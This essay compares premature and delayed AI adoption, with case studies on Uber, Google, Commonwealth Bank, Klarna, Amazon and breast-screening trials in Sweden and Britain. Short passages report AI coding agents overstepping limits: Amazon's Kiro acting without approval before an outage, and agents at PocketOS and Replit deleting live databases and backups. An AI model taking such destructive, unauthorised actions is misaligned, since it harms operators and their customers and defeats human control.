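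Some of the evidence against the change was available beforehand. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators knew that people crossed there away from crosswalks. Uber fixed much of the problem within nine months. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car again had two people in it, with Volvo's braking switched on and a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45.

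There is a fairly strong case that Uber's single-operator tests were premature from society's point of view. Running fewer cars for a few months would have given Uber somewhat less test data. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", ISHN reported. The pedestrian, who had no say in the decision, was killed, while the operator lost her job and Uber lost nine months of road testing.

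The tests were a kind of pilot, since Uber was trying to learn how its system behaved before selling driverless rides. A pilot reduces harm only if the company also limits who can get hurt during it.

### Google after ChatGPT

Uber's stated reason was about scale and did not mention rivals. Google is the best-documented case of a company accepting more risk because of a rival. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's executives were publicly cautious about adding new AI features. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), the company privately treated tools like ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine.

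In response, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI, according to a company presentation seen by The New York Times. It created a fast-track review called the Green Lane, which pressed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products sooner. It also planned to help development teams carry out their own reviews.

In ERM terms, Google raised its risk appetite and moved some of the checking from the second line to the first. It changed the approval process because it feared losing ground, so every later project would face a lighter review, including projects with no serious competitor. But the presentation doesn't show that the change was a mistake or link any particular harm to the faster reviews. Google's earlier reviews may have been too slow, and a threat to its main business was a good reason to reconsider them.

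### Call-centre jobs at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week (ITPro). It also argued that its investment in AI helped customers get answers faster (Cyber Daily, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025).

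The staff union disputed the figure. TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* reports that union members said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union complained to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide it no longer needed the jobs.

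Even the bank's own number looks too small to justify cutting the 45 jobs. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls per job, or nine per working day. If one employee can answer 40 calls a day, the drop would free about ten people. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, or the calls may have been long, but a simple check like this should have prompted questions.

It made sense for the bank to try the bot early because it could easily switch it off again. The decision to cut staff was clearly premature, since experienced staff are harder to replace and the bank could have waited a few more months to see whether calls really fell. The 45 employees faced weeks of uncertainty, their colleagues took on extra work, and customers may have waited longer for an answer. The union provided a check that the bank's own process lacked, and an employer without a union might have gone through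 with the cuts.

The reversal didn't make Commonwealth Bank more cautious about AI in general. In February 2026 it announced a A$90 million, three-year programme to prepare its workforce, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said Australia had to get "really good at adopting this technology". A company that holds this view can still pilot a job cut before making it permanent.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. By May 2024, its chatbot was helping with two thirds of customer requests. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reports that Klarna estimated the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profit by $40 million. The company was cutting costs before selling its shares to the public.

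In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again. In an interview described in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. Companies rarely admit so directly why they misjudged a decision. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, presents the renewed hiring as a reversal of the company's AI-first image.

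The change was smaller than the headlines suggest. Heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that several thousand outsourced human agents stayed in place throughout, so Klarna's customers never had to rely on AI alone. Those agents were a safeguard and made the policy easy to reverse. Klarna hasn't published what the lower quality cost it. If it lost, say, $10 million of business and gained the $40 million it expected, the chatbot was good for Klarna but worse for the customers who got poor answers. Siemiatkowski's statements for and against AI both need some discounting, because boasting of AI savings helps a company that is about to sell shares, and promising a human helps it compete for customers.

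### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro fix a problem without human intervention, and a 13-hour interruption followed. One employee called this and an earlier outage "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which summarised a Financial Times investigation.

Amazon rejected the investigation's conclusion. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could cause the same trouble with any tool or with manual work. The company also said, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer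 had wider permissions than expected.

Even if Amazon is right about the cause, it may have deployed the agent too early. An agent's permissions are part of its deployment, and a company that can't yet control them reliably isn't ready to let the agent work alone. And a person with the same excessive permissions might have hesitated before doing something drastic.

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in a week. Customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* puts the number affected in the millions. The two figures are compatible because few people report an outage. An internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a "trend of incidents" and described new uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not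 yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause of that incident. The note is still valuable evidence because Amazon wrote it for its own engineers. It confirms that the use of AI had grown faster than the controls on it, but it doesn't record what Amazon expected to lose by waiting for those controls. Shoppers lost time, and Amazon and the merchants on its site presumably lost sales. Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

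### How Sweden tested AI in breast screening

All these organisations started using AI first and strengthened their checks later, if at all. Researchers in Sweden did the reverse with AI that helps radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

Lång, Hofvind and colleagues began by running an AI system on old mammograms from 429 women who later had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screening rounds (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). Two radiologists then judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the system had marked the right place. The test put no patient at risk, but it couldn't show how radiologists would behave when using the system.

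The next stage was a randomised trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the ordinary way or with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, so at least one radiologist still read every image.

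The researchers planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women. To count as safe, AI-supported reading had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that it found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 without AI. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and AI reduced the reading work by 44%. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. The last stage took two more years because the researchers had to wait for the cancers that screening had missed to appear.

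| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The women screened with the older method were also at a disadvantage, since AI might have found some of their cancers sooner, but nobody knew that when the trial began.

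The trial found a 12% drop in interval cancers but did not establish that AI prevents them. The researchers had decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the ordinary rate. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it narrowly passed.

The gain in detection also needs care. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Two groups this similar should have about the same number of cancers in total, yet the totals were 420 and 355. Chance may explain part of the difference of 65. Some of these cancers would probably have come to light at a later screening, so finding them early helped. Others might never have caused any harm, and then treatment hurts the patient for nothing. If none of the 65 would have surfaced within two years, the fair comparison with 73.8% is

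(338 − 65) / (420 − 65) = 76.9%.

As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

Many Swedish regions had already begun to adopt AI-supported reading when the final results appeared, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That seems defensible because the earlier stages had shown more cancers found with no more false alarms, each region could go back to two readers, and the remaining uncertainty was about a later outcome. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, still wanted regions to use tested systems and keep monitoring them. A company that can't run a trial of this size can still follow the same order by testing the system on old cases, running it beside the existing process, setting the minimum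 acceptable result in advance, and widening use as the slower evidence comes in.

### Britain's wait

In 2021 the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the health service, declined to recommend AI, explaining its decision in *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021). It had reviewed the published studies and found that no AI system was as good as two expert readers, and that no study had measured AI's effect in practice. The refusal was sound on that evidence, and the committee said what kind of study would change its mind.

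Two years later the UK National Screening Committee agreed to sponsor such a study. Its *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) notes that existing screening prevents 1,300 deaths a year and warns that a poor AI system could miss cancers or send healthy women for biopsies. It mentions that AI could relieve a staff shortage, but does not estimate what women would lose if a good system arrived late. Like many risk registers, it describes the harm of deploying AI in much more detail than the harm of delaying it.

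The British trial plans to include 660,000 women, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). It was due to enrol the first of them in May 2026, five years after the Swedish trial started, and to continue until late 2028. A third will have ordinary screening. If AI helped as much as it did in Sweden, ordinary screening would find about 300 fewer cancers among those 220,000 women than AI-supported screening would:

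220,000 × (6.4 − 5.0) / 1,000 = 308.

Women outside the trial face the same possible loss. Some of them will have a cancer diagnosed later, when it is harder to treat.

British results could differ from Swedish ones, however. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study* reports that an AI system at a screening unit in Derby recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a more promising system from Google, which found 54.1% of cancers in old British images, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it on live images at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the images differed from the earlier ones and the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flagged a case. A service that had relied on the test with old images would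 have launched with the wrong setting.

A British trial is therefore worth having. The British record is weaker for the three years between the decision to sponsor the trial and the first planned enrolment. The health service kept the old method during those years and didn't learn much from the delay, except where separate projects were running. One of these projects found over 10% more cancers with AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. The published documents don't show whether the trial could have started sooner.

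### Which decisions become known

When a company quietly runs a good AI pilot, or quietly drops a bad one, nobody publicises it. The Uber case is public because a woman died and a federal agency investigated. The Commonwealth Bank case became public because a union fought the bank, and the Amazon case because employees talked to reporters. Klarna's reversal was news because the company had boasted so much, and the Air Canada chatbot became famous through a tribunal's decision. Nobody can name the women whose cancers Britain found late because it didn't use AI, so no newspaper will report on them.

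To see how much this can distort a collection of cases, suppose companies make 1,000 decisions about AI, and premature launches and excessive delays are equally common.

| Decision | Number | Chance that it becomes public | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature launch | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Sound launch | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Sound delay | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Excessive delay | 100 | 1% | 1 |

A reader of the 29 public cases would find that 69% were premature launches, although these made up only 10% of the decisions, and would think them 20 times as common as excessive delays. Careful research on each public case wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from leaving out the cases that aren't public.

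Medical trials bias the record in a different way. Successful staged adoption is easier to find in medicine than in insurance or retail because medical researchers publish their methods and results. A private company that ran an equally careful trial might keep the result from its competitors.

Hindsight also makes these decisions harder to judge. An investigator who knows about a death will look for warnings and usually find some, while a company that ignored similar warnings but had no accident is never investigated. Uber's 18 phone violations therefore matter more than the crash in judging its decision, because Uber knew about them beforehand.

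### What incident databases add

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the agent did it with a single command to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company and its customers. The AI Incident Database, another collection, has an entry based on one article, PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

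Such entries can warn other companies about a type of failure. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit had also deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and add a planning-only mode for the agent. A company that had studied that case could have kept its own agents away from live data nine months before the PocketOS deletion. Both cases would also help a risk officer write a realistic register entry, since a backup offers little protection against an agent that can delete it.

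The databases are much less useful for judging when to deploy. They don't record how many agents ran without trouble, so a company can't calculate a failure rate from them. If reported incidents double while the number of agents in use triples, the rate per agent falls by a third, but the database shows only the doubling. Most of the incidents that executives described in IBM's September survey probably never reached the press, and two databases may both count an incident that did.

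The entries also don't explain why a company deployed AI. Crane blames the industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly, but the entries don't record what PocketOS hoped to gain from the agent or what it would have lost by restricting it. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, and the organisation warns that the summary doesn't represent its official views. Incident databases are also poorly suited to recording delays in adoption, because someone would have to estimate what would have happened if the organisation had acted, which is far harder than recording an outage.

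### Cutting back the human check

In most of the documented cases of haste, the organisation reduced people's role before it had good evidence of what they contributed.

| Case | Human check reduced | Evidence beforehand | Who bore the loss | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Second operator | Phone violations pointed the other way | The pedestrian; the operator; Uber | Uber restored the second operator |
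| Google | Time and independence of reviews | Not public | Not known | Faster reviews |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 call-centre jobs | Disputed call figures | Staff; perhaps customers | The bank kept the jobs |
| Klarna | Hiring of human agents | Mainly cost | Customers, to an unknown degree | Klarna hired people again |
| Amazon | Approval before an agent acts | Safeguards incomplete | Shoppers, merchants and Amazon | Senior engineers must approve changes |
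| Swedish screening | Second radiologist for low-risk images | Tests on old images, then a trial | No group clearly, though some treatment may be needless | Wider use with monitoring |

The Swedish trial cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, nearly as large a cut as Uber's from two operators per car to one, so reducing human involvement isn't a mistake in itself. Unlike Uber, the researchers kept a comparison group, so they could see whether having one fewer reader mattered. The Commonwealth Bank could have done something similar by routing calls to the bot in half its call centres for three months and counting the calls in both halves.

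The pattern fits how AI projects make money, since much of the saving comes from needing fewer people. In four of the five corporate cases, cost, scale or convenience explains the decision at least as well as fear of rivals. Only Google's documents directly link a change in risk to a competitor. Companies may be more willing to admit to cutting costs than to panicking, but these records give limited support to the idea that the risk of inaction usually drives premature deployment.

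This pattern could also come from which cases get reported. A company that removed a human check and had no trouble would not make the news, and reporters notice when a company brings people back. To learn whether removing the check is usually a mistake, a researcher would need to find companies that removed it without harm, and others that kept their second operator and lost business because of it.
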